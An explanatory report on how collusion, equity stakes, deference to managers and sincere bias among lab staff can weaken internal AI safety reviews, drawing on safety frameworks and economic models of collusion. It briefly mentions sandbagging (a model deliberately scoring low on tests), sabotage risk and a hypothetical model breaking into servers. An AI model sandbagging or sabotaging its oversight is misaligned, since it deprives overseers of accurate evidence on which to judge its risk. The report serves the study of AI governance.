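# Insider collusion and the reliability of internal AI safety reviews

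## What is an internal AI safety review, and where can it fail?

In an internal AI safety review, a company's own staff judge whether an AI model, or a training run that will produce one, is safe enough to proceed with. The companies that build the most capable models, "labs" for short, hold these reviews before they continue a training run, before they let employees use the model for real work, and before they release it to the public. The harms they are concerned with are rare and very large. A model might break into well-defended computer systems, act against the wishes of the people who run it, or help someone with little training make a biological weapon.

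Labs mostly wrote the rules for these reviews themselves. After an international summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve of them published safety frameworks, documents in which a lab sets out the dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it must do when it finds one. Lawmakers have since begun to build on these documents. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that California can fine a large lab up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation.

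The company normally judges a model's safety itself. A reviewer here is anyone in the lab who tests, assesses or signs off on a model's safety, from a junior tester to the chief executive. The development team is the staff who build the model and want it trained or released. Reviewers and developers work for the same employer, and a reviewer who reports a danger may delay a colleague's launch. So an outsider who learns that a lab found no serious risk has to wonder whether there was none or whether somebody kept quiet about one.

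### One finding, from the tester to the board

Suppose a tester gives a new model a copy of some well-defended server software and a one-line instruction to break in. Overnight, the model finds a flaw nobody knew about, writes code to exploit it, and gets in. In the morning, the tester has a log of everything the model did.

She shows it to her team lead. In writing it up, the lead decides whether the result was a fluke, whether to run the test again, and whether it belongs on the first page or in an appendix. A review group reads the write-up, compares it with the thresholds in the framework and gives its advice. An executive then decides. The board may learn of the result before the decision, after it, or not at all. Each person passes on less than they received, so thousands of lines of log become a page, then a paragraph in a recommendation, then a yes or a no.

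Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a panel of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. The group can advise approval or ask for more tests or stronger protections, as OpenAI explained when it published the framework. The company's leadership then accepts or rejects the advice, and the group cannot overrule its decision on a launch. The board's Safety and Security Committee has overseen major releases since 2024, according to a progress report that OpenAI (2025) wrote for the Paris AI summit. The full board can reverse leadership's decision.

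The two ends of the path are less clear. Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) describes a dispute over whether the team that does the assessing still exists. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026, and OpenAI replied that the team remains. At the top end, OpenAI describes three stages in its November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk* (research in sealed-off test environments, use by employees, and public release) and says that a model must pass a safety review to move to the next. But it says only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee. Read literally, this means a review could finish without either body seeing it. These powers may also change soon, since OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls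 AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

At Anthropic, two people decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans go ahead. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in effect since July 2026, in-house experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. (A new model that is significantly more capable than its predecessors gets a separate analysis between reports.) Other employees criticise the draft. The report and the criticism then go to the two decision-makers, who are the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. The policy has no rule for disagreements between them.

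The board normally learns of a decision afterwards, as does the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who elect some of Anthropic's directors. Both receive the decision, the report and the internal criticism, so an objection that the two executives dismissed still reaches people above them. In one situation, which involves competitors, the board and the trust must give their approval.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework left approval of the company's response to a dangerous finding to corporate governance bodies. It named several councils as examples, including the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council. A reader can't tell from this which council would see the tester's log, or whether an executive could overrule a council. Google has since revised the framework, so these details may have changed.

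Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and found it generally unclear who holds the final decision or a veto. Only Anthropic described in any detail an executive whose job is managing risk. The scores reflect what labs had published by 2025, and a lab may behave better or worse than its documents suggest. Still, if nobody has written down who can stop a launch, a tester who finds a problem doesn't know whom to convince.

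### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Until early 2026, Anthropic's executives had less room to accept a finding and go ahead anyway, because the company had promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. The promise allowed some flexibility. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, if the company couldn't immediately put in place the stricter protections a model needed, it would act promptly to reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level. But what counted as acceptable depended on the model's own danger, regardless of what other labs were doing.

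Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic argues that if one careful lab pauses while the others carry on, the least careful labs set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research, which could leave the world less safe. Anthropic therefore separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it declines to commit to doing the latter on its own.

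Anthropic still makes two conditional promises to delay. First, if it has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until it can match them. "Highly capable" means, roughly, that the model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI is doubling the pace of AI progress. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes this as a very high bar. In all other cases, Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing but has not committed to it.

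Anthropic's two decision-makers can now accept the tester's finding in full, acknowledge in the Risk Report that the risk is high in absolute terms, and proceed by arguing that rivals' models make the added risk small. If that comparison plays a major role, the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report. The company must also publish its reasoning, with some redactions. These are real checks, but the tester can contribute little to the argument about rivals, because her log of a break-in is not evidence of what competitors are doing.

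Reviewers may be more honest when a finding doesn't automatically stop a launch, because writing "this is dangerous" then does less harm to their colleagues. If a finding does automatically stop the launch, everyone with a stake in the launch has a reason to prevent the finding. But an honest report protects nobody if people ignore it, so it is hard to say whether the gain in honesty makes up for the weaker consequence.

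### Four ways for a danger to get through

An internal review can fail to stop a dangerous model because nobody looked for the danger, because people looked and didn't find it, because someone found it and didn't report it, or because an executive received the report and went ahead anyway. These failures have different remedies, and dishonesty plays a different part in each.

Safety frameworks give labs a good deal of freedom not to look for some risks. Stelling and colleagues found that most labs scored near zero on commitments to search for risks that nobody has yet identified. Labs concentrate on a fixed list, typically weapons and cyberattacks. Under OpenAI's framework, the company regularly tests a capability only if it meets five criteria, one of which is that the company can measure it. A danger for which nobody has built a test goes on a second list, for further research. That's a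 reasonable way to use testers' time, but a danger that is hard to measure can still be serious. One example is the manipulation of people by AI. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, the company describes its approach to that risk as exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to tests before it.

Testers can look for a capability and still miss it. A model's score depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out its best performance, for instance by letting it reason step by step before it answers or by taking the best of many attempts. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted in its policy's public change log (Anthropic, 2026) that some of its tests had lacked these techniques. It judged a serious underestimate unlikely, and its decision to publish the lapse is evidence of its candour. A harder problem is "sandbagging",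 in which a model does worse on a test than it would in real use. OpenAI treats sandbagging as a research topic, which is one reason no lab can fully trust a low score.

Even after someone finds a danger, news of it can stop partway through a review because each reader depends on what the previous writer included. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, governance researcher Jonas Schuett (2022) proposes that AI companies adopt a scheme from banking and aviation in which the people who build a product manage its risks first, a second group supports and challenges them, and internal audit checks both. He cites a criticism from earlier work that the second group may not realise it sees only what the first chooses to show it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group would be in that position if the team lead left the break-in out of the write-up. Anthropic tries to limit the problem by giving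 the unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees (before July 2026, it promised the full text to all staff with regular clearance). Some of these employees might notice an omission, but those who never knew of the log could not notice that it was missing.

Finally, a finding can reach the executives and be overruled. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, executives have the right to decide against a worried reviewer, so this can happen even when everyone follows the rules and every reviewer is honest. It doesn't always happen. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had met its framework's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack capability, the first of its models to do so, and that the model required stronger safeguards. This was unwelcome news for a company with a product to launch, but OpenAI published it. The case is good evidence that OpenAI's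 review path can work, though it doesn't show how many other findings were stopped before they reached the executives.

### Collusion, and what others can check

Collusion is an understanding, spoken or unspoken, between a reviewer and the people under review to hide or soften a finding. Suppose the head of the development team asks the tester to describe the break-in as a one-off and to delay the repeat run until after the launch. She goes along, expecting his support when she comes up for promotion.

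In tacit collusion, people stay quiet without agreeing to, because each expects the others to stay quiet and gains by doing the same. For example, three testers might each notice that a model was tested without step-by-step reasoning, so its score is too low. None of them mentions it, because each expects the other two to say nothing and thinks that anyone who speaks up alone will be blamed for delaying the launch. Because the testers never discussed it, no email or confession could later reveal an agreement.

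Collusion of either kind explains why people don't report some findings, and sometimes why nobody runs a test. If a tester and a development team both expect an unwelcome result, the easiest course is to leave the test off the plan, which spares everyone from lying. Outsiders have difficulty telling whether weak elicitation is an honest mistake or a way to avoid looking. When an executive overrules a clear warning, the reviewer has already done her job, so making reviewers more honest won't help. That failure depends on who holds the power to decide.

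How easily people can collude depends on the kind of information they hold. A person can conceal hard information but can't forge it. The tester's log is hard information because she could delete it but couldn't invent a break-in that a colleague could reproduce with the same model and software. Soft information is a judgement that nobody else can verify. Whether the break-in puts the model over OpenAI's Critical threshold is a soft question, because one version of that threshold refers to exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The break-in involved only one server, and how many systems count as "many" is a matter of judgement. OpenAI acknowledges that deciding whether a model has reached a threshold involves "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

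Anthropic ran into the same difficulty in February 2026, when it had to decide whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It concluded that the model had not, but added that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". To avoid relying on those assessments alone, it also published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model. There is no sign of bad faith here, but a reviewer who skews a subjective judgement to please a colleague may write exactly what an honest reviewer would have written, and reviews rely more on such judgements as models get closer to a threshold.

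## What do reviewers share with the people they review?

The tester whose model broke into a server overnight probably owns shares in the lab. Her manager may also be responsible for meeting the launch date. She likes the developers, and she may think that other labs are more careless than her own. Each of these gives her a reason to describe the break-in mildly. Some of these reasons are stronger for her team lead, or for the executive who decides about the launch.

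### Shares and options

Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI hold a lot of company stock, so a delayed launch can cost both reviewers and developers money. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It sold shares at $83 and trading opened at $111.50, which valued the company at about $2 trillion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

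Anthropic's staff hold options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price) and restricted stock units (promises of shares once an employee has met certain conditions). At the end of September 2026, options covered 1.77 billion shares at an average price of $2.91, and units covered another 1.03 billion. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* (2026) values the total at $232.5 billion at the listing price, or nearly $44 million for each of 5,300 employees. Few people will hold close to that average, because early staff own far more than recent recruits. The research firm Sacra estimated that about 2,800 current and former employees could each hold at least $1 million in vested equity, which they have already earned. The Standard's *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* notes that Reuters could not verify the estimate.

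OpenAI is still a private company, and its staff have sold shares mainly in rounds that the company arranges. *OpenAI-Aktie* (Walter, 2026) reports that current and former employees sold about $7 billion of shares back to OpenAI in 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion. A similar sale in October 2025 valued the company at $500 billion, and one in November 2024 valued it at $157 billion. Anyone who kept shares between those sales has seen how much they gain when the company grows.

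Everyone in the chain faces this pressure, but rank doesn't reliably indicate how much. A junior tester who joined Anthropic in 2021 may own more stock than a senior manager who arrived last year. Executives can also hold very large stakes. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of its two decision-makers on risk, held 1,717,000 unvested stock units at the end of 2025. That many shares would be worth about $143 million at the listing price, on top of his co-founder stake.

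Before the listing, most of Anthropic's restricted stock units could not pay out until the company went public, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* (2026) explains. A finding serious enough to delay the listing would therefore have delayed everyone's awards. The listing removed that incentive to avoid such findings, but staff can now watch their share price every day. Outside shareholders have little formal power to demand faster launches, because the co-founders' special share carries 50.1% of the vote and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, but reviewers are still worse off when the share price falls.

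### Do options keep employees quiet?

The most direct evidence comes from accounting scandals. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, examined 784 shareholder lawsuits that accused 663 companies of misstating their results between 1996 and 2011. They compared these companies with all the firms in a large executive-pay database that faced no such accusation, according to Athens CEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few* (2016). They asked whether companies gave ordinary employees more stock options during the alleged misreporting, and whether those options were associated with employees staying silent.

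Both turned out to be true. During the alleged violations, the accused companies granted ordinary employees options on an average of 2.49% of their shares, compared with 1.62% in the comparison group, according to Posner's (2016) summary of the study. The accused companies' figure was 2.17% beforehand and 1.67% after the violations became public. Companies where nobody blew the whistle had granted options on 2.44% of their shares during the violation, 78% more than the 1.37% at companies where an employee did.

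Options give an employee an obvious reason to keep quiet about inflated accounts, since the truth would bring down the share price. But the researchers could not observe why anyone stayed silent, and they call their evidence "circumstantial". A published critique, *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, agrees and finds the results puzzling in several respects. Other explanations are possible. For instance, a company that grants few options may also treat its staff badly, and resentful staff may be quicker to report the company. The sample also leaves out fraud that nobody discovered, so if options are very effective at keeping people quiet, it is missing the clearest cases.

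The study is a fair reason to expect equity to suppress some reports at an AI lab, though we can't use it to estimate how many. Even if a lab grants stock only to recruit good people, and not to discourage reports, a reviewer with $5 million in shares has the same reason to worry about the share price.

### Owners also lose from a disaster

If a lab's model caused a catastrophe, the lab's shares might become worthless, so employees who own shares should want to hear about dangers early. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* describes the general argument that long-term owners benefit when someone stops an abuse before it gets out of control. The argument is stronger at Anthropic than at many companies. An employee who has just received an option to buy shares at today's price loses little if the price falls, because the option was not yet worth much. An Anthropic employee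 who can buy an $83 share for $2.91 has almost as much to lose as someone who owns the share outright.

A tester who owns shares in the company can still do better financially by not reporting the break-in. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that she owns $5 million in shares, and that reporting it would delay the launch and lower the share price by 2%, costing her $100,000. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that the model would cause a disaster that wipes out the company, and that her report would prevent it. The report then saves her $50,000 on average, which is less than it costs her. She would break even if the chance of disaster were 2%.

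A 1% chance of a catastrophe is far too high for everybody else, since most of the harm would fall on people who own no shares in the lab. The tester can't lose more than her $5 million, however many people the model hurts. If a delay barely moved the share price, even a small chance of disaster would give her a financial reason to report. So ownership helps most when the danger is likely or a delay would cost shareholders little, and least with the rare and very large harms that safety frameworks mainly address.

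Restrictions on selling could make owners more careful, because they can't sell before the trouble starts. Anthropic's employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day and may sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results. Most existing holders face some restrictions for up to 180 days, but a danger might take much longer than that to appear. *The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers' Decisions* (Rose, Brink and Norman, 2018) describes an experiment that compared restricted stock with stock that managers could sell freely. Restricted stock made managers more likely to blow the whistle when a large reward was available, but could discourage them when there was no such reward. Testers don't normally get a reward for taking a finding to their team lead, so making them hold their shares for longer could discourage them from doing it.

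### Pay, promotion and the boss's opinion

A tester's pay and promotion usually depend on what her manager thinks of her work. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) presents an economic model of how this affects honest reporting. In the model, a boss wants to know some quantity, and an employee investigates it. The harder he works, the more accurate his estimate becomes. The boss has her own, rougher estimate. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains that if nobody ever learns the true answer, the boss can only reward the employee for coming close to her estimate.

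This works well as long as the employee has no idea what the boss thinks. His best guess at her estimate is then his best guess at the truth, so he works hard and reports what he finds. Once he has some idea of her opinion, he can do better by moving his report towards it.

Suppose the tester's experiments suggest that the model could break into 60% of well-defended servers, but her lead has said he would guess 20%. She can reasonably move a little towards his guess, because he may know something she doesn't. If her evidence deserves four times as much weight as his hunch, her honest estimate is 52% (four-fifths of 60 plus one-fifth of 20). But if her bonus depends on agreeing with him, she is better off reporting 20%. Nobody has offered her anything, so this differs from a hidden transfer, in which the reviewed side gives a reviewer a favour that the principal can't see.

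Prendergast finds that a company may do best without performance pay, since an employee who gains nothing by agreeing with his manager has no reason to distort what he reports. But he also has less reason to work hard. That could matter a great deal in a safety review, because drawing out a model's best performance takes patience, and a tester on a flat salary might stop after the first failed attempt.

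The assumption that nobody learns the true answer fits AI safety well. If a lab launches a model that had a 1% chance of causing a disaster and nothing happens, nobody can tell whether the tester who said 1% was more accurate than the one who said 0.01%. But a colleague can check the log of the break-in by repeating the test, so the lab can reward the tester for being right. The pressure to conform is therefore greatest for soft information such as risk estimates.

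The pressure to agree with a superior mainly affects the tester and the team lead, and it is strongest where the manager who rates them also wants the launch. The chief executive answers only to the board, but the pressure on others can still mislead him. If everyone below him has guessed his opinion and adjusted towards it, the report that reaches him will seem to confirm what he already believed.

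### Release deadlines

A deadline can weaken a review even if nobody wants to hide anything. If the launch is on Friday and repeating the break-in would take a week, the team lead has to choose between delaying the launch and reporting a single result. The tester has less time to look for problems, and the executive has to explain any delay to customers and investors. The lead probably feels the deadline most, because they decide which tests are worth the time.

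There is little good evidence on how often this happens at labs. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) suggest that publishing the results of outside reviews could reduce the pressure to release untested models, but they assume the pressure exists and don't measure it.

Anthropic's accounts give some idea of what is at stake for its executives. The company has committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. It has to pay whether or not a model launches on time, but it can afford to wait, at least for a while. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and expected another $79.4 billion from the listing, together about three times what it owes in the next year.

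On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over training and releasing models, and added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." He argued that the extra money strengthens the company's resolve, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He has a point, since a company close to bankruptcy would find it harder to delay. But the money may not ease the pressure on a team lead who is a week behind schedule, and the lead decides whether to repeat the test.

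### Loyalty to colleagues

The tester may soften her report because she doesn't want to spoil months of work by people she likes. In a survey of more than 42,000 US government employees, those who cared more about loyalty were less likely to report wrongdoing, according to Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality*. How people felt about their employer and whether they worried about their jobs made little difference. The survey shows a correlation, and it concerned reporting colleagues for unethical behaviour, which is more serious than saying their model needs another test. Still, it suggests that friendship might influence even a reviewer whose job and income are secure.

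Loyalty most affects the tester and the team lead, who have to keep working with the developers. It can also extend to a whole profession. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, said in a New York Times article carried by The Irish Times in September 2026 that people had long avoided speaking publicly about AI's dangers for fear of seeming too alarmist. A tester who worries about sounding alarmist in public may well worry about it in a meeting too, although Leahy has an obvious interest in the subject and talking to a journalist is different from talking to a team lead.

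### The belief that a rival would be worse

Someone who cares deeply about safety can still decide that a launch must go ahead, because she thinks her lab is more careful than its competitors and that a delay would be dangerous if it let one of them get ahead. Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its promise to pause unilaterally. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi concludes from the company's share prospectus that Anthropic also expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve AI.

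The belief may be correct. If a competitor would release a more dangerous model next month, stopping a fairly safe one might do no good. An executive deciding on a launch can reasonably take that into account, and some safety frameworks encourage this. Homewood and colleagues note that Meta and OpenAI define acceptable risk partly by what competitors have already released.

The belief becomes a problem when it affects the report. Whether the model can break into a server doesn't depend on what another lab is doing, so the tester should give the same answer whatever she thinks of the competition. If she softens it because she believes the launch is for the best, the executive can't weigh the danger against the competition himself, because she has already done so without telling him. Competitive pressure affects everyone in the chain, but taking it into account is most properly the executive's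 job. The pressure is also hard to argue against, since each lab can make the same argument about the others.

### How judgement bends without dishonesty

The tester so far has known what she was doing, but people can also give a biased judgement and sincerely believe it. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call this "moral seduction" in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, and say that professionals often don't realise how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

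In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) asked 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms whether they would approve a company's accounts in each of five short cases where the accounting rules gave no clear answer. The researchers told half of the auditors that the company had hired them and the other half that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved the accounts 29% of the time, and those working for the investor 21%.

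The client made a difference even though the company was imaginary and nobody's fee depended on the answer. The auditors also had reasons to be on their guard. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, a firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and their consent form included the phrase "Auditor independence and bias". The effect didn't shrink with experience, or when the auditors worked out the right accounting for themselves before judging the company's version.

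This experiment can't show whether the auditors believed their answers. In a second one, the researchers asked members of the public to advise either the buyer or the seller of a company. Afterwards, the advisers privately told the researchers what they thought the company was worth, and earned extra money for coming close to an expert panel's estimate of $14 million. Sellers' advisers averaged $17.6 million and buyers' advisers $9.8 million. They would have earned more by being accurate, so they probably believed what they wrote. The buyers' advisers said that their role had lowered their estimates by $0.13 million on average, but those estimates averaged $4.2 million less than the experts'.

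The researchers also gave some advisers a flat fee, others a share of their client's gains and others the chance of future business, but the type of payment had no significant effect on the private estimates. In a third experiment, it made no significant difference whether the advisers had a friendly chat with their clients or never met them. Taking a client's side was apparently enough to bias the advisers' estimates. Moore and colleagues suggest that once people have argued for one side, the arguments for that side come to mind more easily.

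Money and friendship may still matter. Each experiment had only 56 advisers, the sums were a few dollars, and the friendships lasted a few minutes. A lab employee may have millions of dollars in shares and years of friendship at stake. But the experiments do suggest that taking away the tester's shares wouldn't make her neutral if she still saw herself as part of the launch team.

Suppose a reviewer has spent six months helping the developers get the model ready. When she asks herself whether one server counts as "many hardened real-world critical systems", the reasons to say no may occur to her first. She isn't lying, so the threat of punishment for lying won't change her mind. If her job were to find as many faults as possible, the same tendency might make her too strict. The bias could affect anyone in the chain, including an executive who has promised customers a new model.

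### Reviewers who joined because of the risks

Many people work on AI safety because they are frightened of what AI could do, and this fear is the best reason to expect them to resist all these pressures. In the survey of government employees, concern for others was the strongest predictor of whistleblowing. In a second study, 150 people from many professions greatly overestimated how much conditions at work mattered and underestimated the importance of morality. An outsider who looks only at a tester's shares and salary might make the same mistake.

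Government employees don't own stock in their employer, however, so the survey doesn't show whether concern for others holds up against a few million dollars. Still, in September 2026, safety researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI spoke publicly about the dangers of AI even though both companies were planning to list on the stock market, so owning equity doesn't keep everyone quiet. But saying that the whole industry should slow down is easier than saying that your friends' model shouldn't launch on Friday. And when the most worried people resign, the reviewers who remain may be less worried.

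Conscience is probably a good protection against deleting the log, because the tester would know exactly what she was hiding and whom it might hurt. It is a weaker protection when she believes that her lab must stay ahead of a more reckless rival, since she may then feel that launching is right. If she has sincerely persuaded herself that the break-in was a fluke, she will not feel that she is doing anything wrong.

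## How does collusion between a reviewer and a development team work?

Anyone who pays one person to check another's work runs the risk that the two will collude. Economists have modeled this problem mathematically since the 1980s. Their models leave out sincere bias and most office politics, but they help to work out what a reviewer's silence is worth to each side and which remedies reduce the incentive to collude, though one popular remedy can increase it.

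### Tirole's three people

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (working paper 1985, journal article 1986), the economist Jean Tirole describes a principal, a supervisor and an agent. His main example is a workshop. A worker, the agent, makes parts, some of them faulty. An engineer, the supervisor, takes a sample, counts the faulty parts and reports the number to the owner, the principal. The owner sees the delivery but can't tell good parts from bad. She would like to pay the worker less when there are many faults, so that he takes more care. But she depends on the engineer's count, and the engineer can always report fewer faults than he found.

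In a lab, the head of development has the worker's role, the tester or her team lead has the engineer's, and the chief executive or the board has the owner's. The overnight break-in corresponds to a faulty part.

Suppose first that the owner can see every payment and favour that passes between the engineer and the worker. She can then pay the engineer a fixed wage whatever he reports, which gives him no reason to lie. If she worries that he has no reason to tell the truth either, she can add a tiny bonus for each fault he reports. She can now set the worker's pay as if she had inspected the parts herself, and she has to pay the engineer only what he could earn elsewhere.

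Now suppose that the worker can reward the engineer in secret, which Tirole calls a hidden transfer. An engineer on a fixed wage loses nothing by changing the number, so a small favour is enough to persuade him. If the owner pays him more for reporting faults, the two men can still send whichever report brings them the most money in total and divide it between them. The worker no longer suffers for making faulty parts, so he stops taking care. Tirole concludes that the supervisor is "completely useless" and that the owner would do better not to hire one.

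The result is so extreme because the owner never learns anything more about the parts. If customers sent the bad ones back, she could tie the engineer's pay to returns, and he would have some reason to press the worker to do better. A lab learns some things after a launch, for instance when users find a flaw, but it learns little about disasters it avoided by luck.

Tirole's 1986 article contains a milder version, in which the supervisor can hide evidence but can't invent it, as Mookherjee (2009) explains in *Incentives in Hierarchies*. The principal keeps him honest by paying him for evidence that the agent would like to hide, and by giving the agent less to gain from hiding it. The first measure costs her money, and the second makes the agent work less hard. A supervisor who is too afraid of risk for her to tie his pay to his reports can still be worth hiring, because he passes on evidence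 that the agent wants her to see. A lab reviewer like that would carefully document that a safe model is safe, but would be no use when a model is dangerous.

A supervisor's secret deals with workers don't harm the owner of a workshop if the supervisor bears the whole outcome. If the outcome is a sum of money and the supervisor is indifferent to risk, the owner can take a fixed payment and let him keep whatever the workshop earns above it. Each fault he hides then reduces his own income. For this to work in an AI lab, the reviewer would have to bear the entire loss from a catastrophe, including the losses of strangers. Nobody can do that, and even the lab can't lose more than it is worth.

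### Favours and long acquaintance

Tirole treats hidden transfers as money to keep the mathematics simple, but he expects most of them to be favours, because a payment leaves evidence. He draws on the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a French accounting agency and the state tobacco monopoly and found it very hard to get information from foremen about their shops. The foremen usually sided with their workers, and in return they had a quieter shop and the workers blamed people higher up when things went wrong.

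An owner may see the favour and still be unable to act on it, because the person who gave it can justify it on merit. A defence contractor that hires an official it used to deal with can always say that he is talented. A head of development who recommends a helpful tester for a better job on the next model can also say that she is talented, and may be right.

No court will enforce a bargain like this, so each side has to trust the other. Tirole argues that they can if they expect to deal with each other again. If the tester promised to stay quiet and then reported the break-in, the head of development could withdraw his support at every later launch. People who meet only once can't punish each other this way, although custom, or a reluctance to hurt someone face to face, may still lead them to keep the bargain.

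Collusion should therefore get easier the longer a reviewer and a team work together. Tirole thinks this helps explain why firms hire consultants, why France has a corps of civil servants who move between organisations, and why journals use anonymous referees. But he notes that consultants often see less than insiders do. A lab would face the same trade-off, since a tester who has spent months with a model knows where to look for problems.

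The tester may have known her superiors as long as she has known the developers, and she wants their good opinion too. Tirole gives two reasons why supervisors still tend to side with the agent. First, the agent often knows what the supervisor saw and can tell whether the supervisor kept his promise, while the principal has to guess whether the supervisor has been loyal. Second, senior people change jobs more often. The second reason is weak at a lab whose founders still run it, but the first applies, because the developers can read the tester's log and the chief executive probably never will.

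Tirole also suggests why a supervisor might stay silent without receiving a favour. If he decided in advance how closely to watch the agent, reporting a serious mistake means admitting that he didn't watch closely enough. For example, a team lead who approved a hasty test plan has a reason not to report what it missed.

Tirole draws his evidence from case studies and everyday examples, some of which he calls "casual empiricism". This evidence makes it plausible that favours and long relationships cause silence, but it doesn't show how common they are in any industry.

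### The price of an honest report

*Monitoring and Collusion with "Soft" Information* (Baliga, 1999) restates Tirole's later result on how much a principal must pay a supervisor to report honestly. The agent would give up almost all of his gain from the supervisor's silence to secure it, but the supervisor may receive only part of what he gives. If silence is worth $100 to the agent and half of what he gives reaches the supervisor, he can offer a benefit of up to $50. The principal must then pay the supervisor at least $50 for a report that hurts the agent. If the supervisor received everything the agent gave, the principal would have to pay the full $100, and the report would save her nothing.

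A reviewer at a lab has two more things to consider. She may gain from the launch herself, and somebody may later discover that she kept quiet. Khalil and Lawarree (2006) treat the risk of later detection as the cost of colluding, and the same idea works here. If she reports, she receives a reward, w. If she stays silent, she receives the team's favours and her own gain from the launch, less the penalty she can expect for being found out. Reporting is at least as good for her when

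w ≥ kG + E − qF

where G is the development team's gain from her silence, k is the share of that gain that reaches her, E is her own gain from the launch, q is the chance of exposure, and F is her penalty if it happens.

Suppose the tester's silence is worth 100 to the team (the numbers are invented and in thousands of dollars), and half of that can reach her. Her shares would gain 20 from the launch, but there is a 10% chance that someone exposes her, which would cost her 100. Silence is then worth 50 + 20 − 10 = 60 to her, so the lab has to offer her at least 60 for an honest report. The table shows the smallest reward that works when one or two of these numbers change.

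| Situation | Favours (kG) | Own gain (E) | Expected penalty (qF) | Smallest reward (w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 20 | 10 | 60 |
| Heavier penalties on the team raise its gain from silence to 200 | 100 | 20 | 10 | 110 |
| Outside audits raise the chance of exposure to 50% | 50 | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| Heavier penalties and outside audits together | 100 | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| The tester owns no shares | 50 | 0 | 10 | 40 |

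Testers don't normally get anything for an unwelcome finding, so in practice w is about zero, or below zero if colleagues retaliate. Without a reward, the tester at the starting point would report only if the chance of exposure were at least 70%, or if her penalty were 700 instead of 100. A lab can do little more than dismiss her and withhold shares she hasn't yet earned, which limits how far it can rely on F.

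E can also include the tester's conscience. Suppose she would hate to see a dangerous model launched, and the launch is worth −50 to her even after counting her shares. Silence is then worth 50 − 50 − 10 = −10, so she reports without any reward. Hiring testers who care about safety may therefore cost less than paying indifferent ones to report, as long as the testers recognise the danger when they see it.

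The condition assumes that a reviewer either reports a finding or stays silent, but a real reviewer can also soften it by degrees. Suppose moving the break-in to an appendix gives the team 80 of the 100 it wants. Even if outside auditors catch half of outright concealment, they might hold an appendix against her only 10% of the time. Softening is then worth 40 + 20 − 10 = 50 to her. A reward of 20 would stop her from deleting the log, but she would still move the break-in to the appendix.

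### Harsher penalties and random audits

Punishing the development team more severely when a reviewer finds something wrong can make collusion more expensive to prevent. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) studies this problem in companies where shareholders use auditors to check on a manager who knows more about the business than they do. A heavier punishment gives the manager more to lose from an honest report, so he can offer the auditor a larger bribe, and the shareholders have to spend more to prevent collusion. In the table, doubling the team's gain from silence raises the price of honesty from 60 to 110. Kofman and Lawarree find that shareholders shouldn't aim for the greatest possible deterrence, even if punishments have no upper limit and audits cost nothing.

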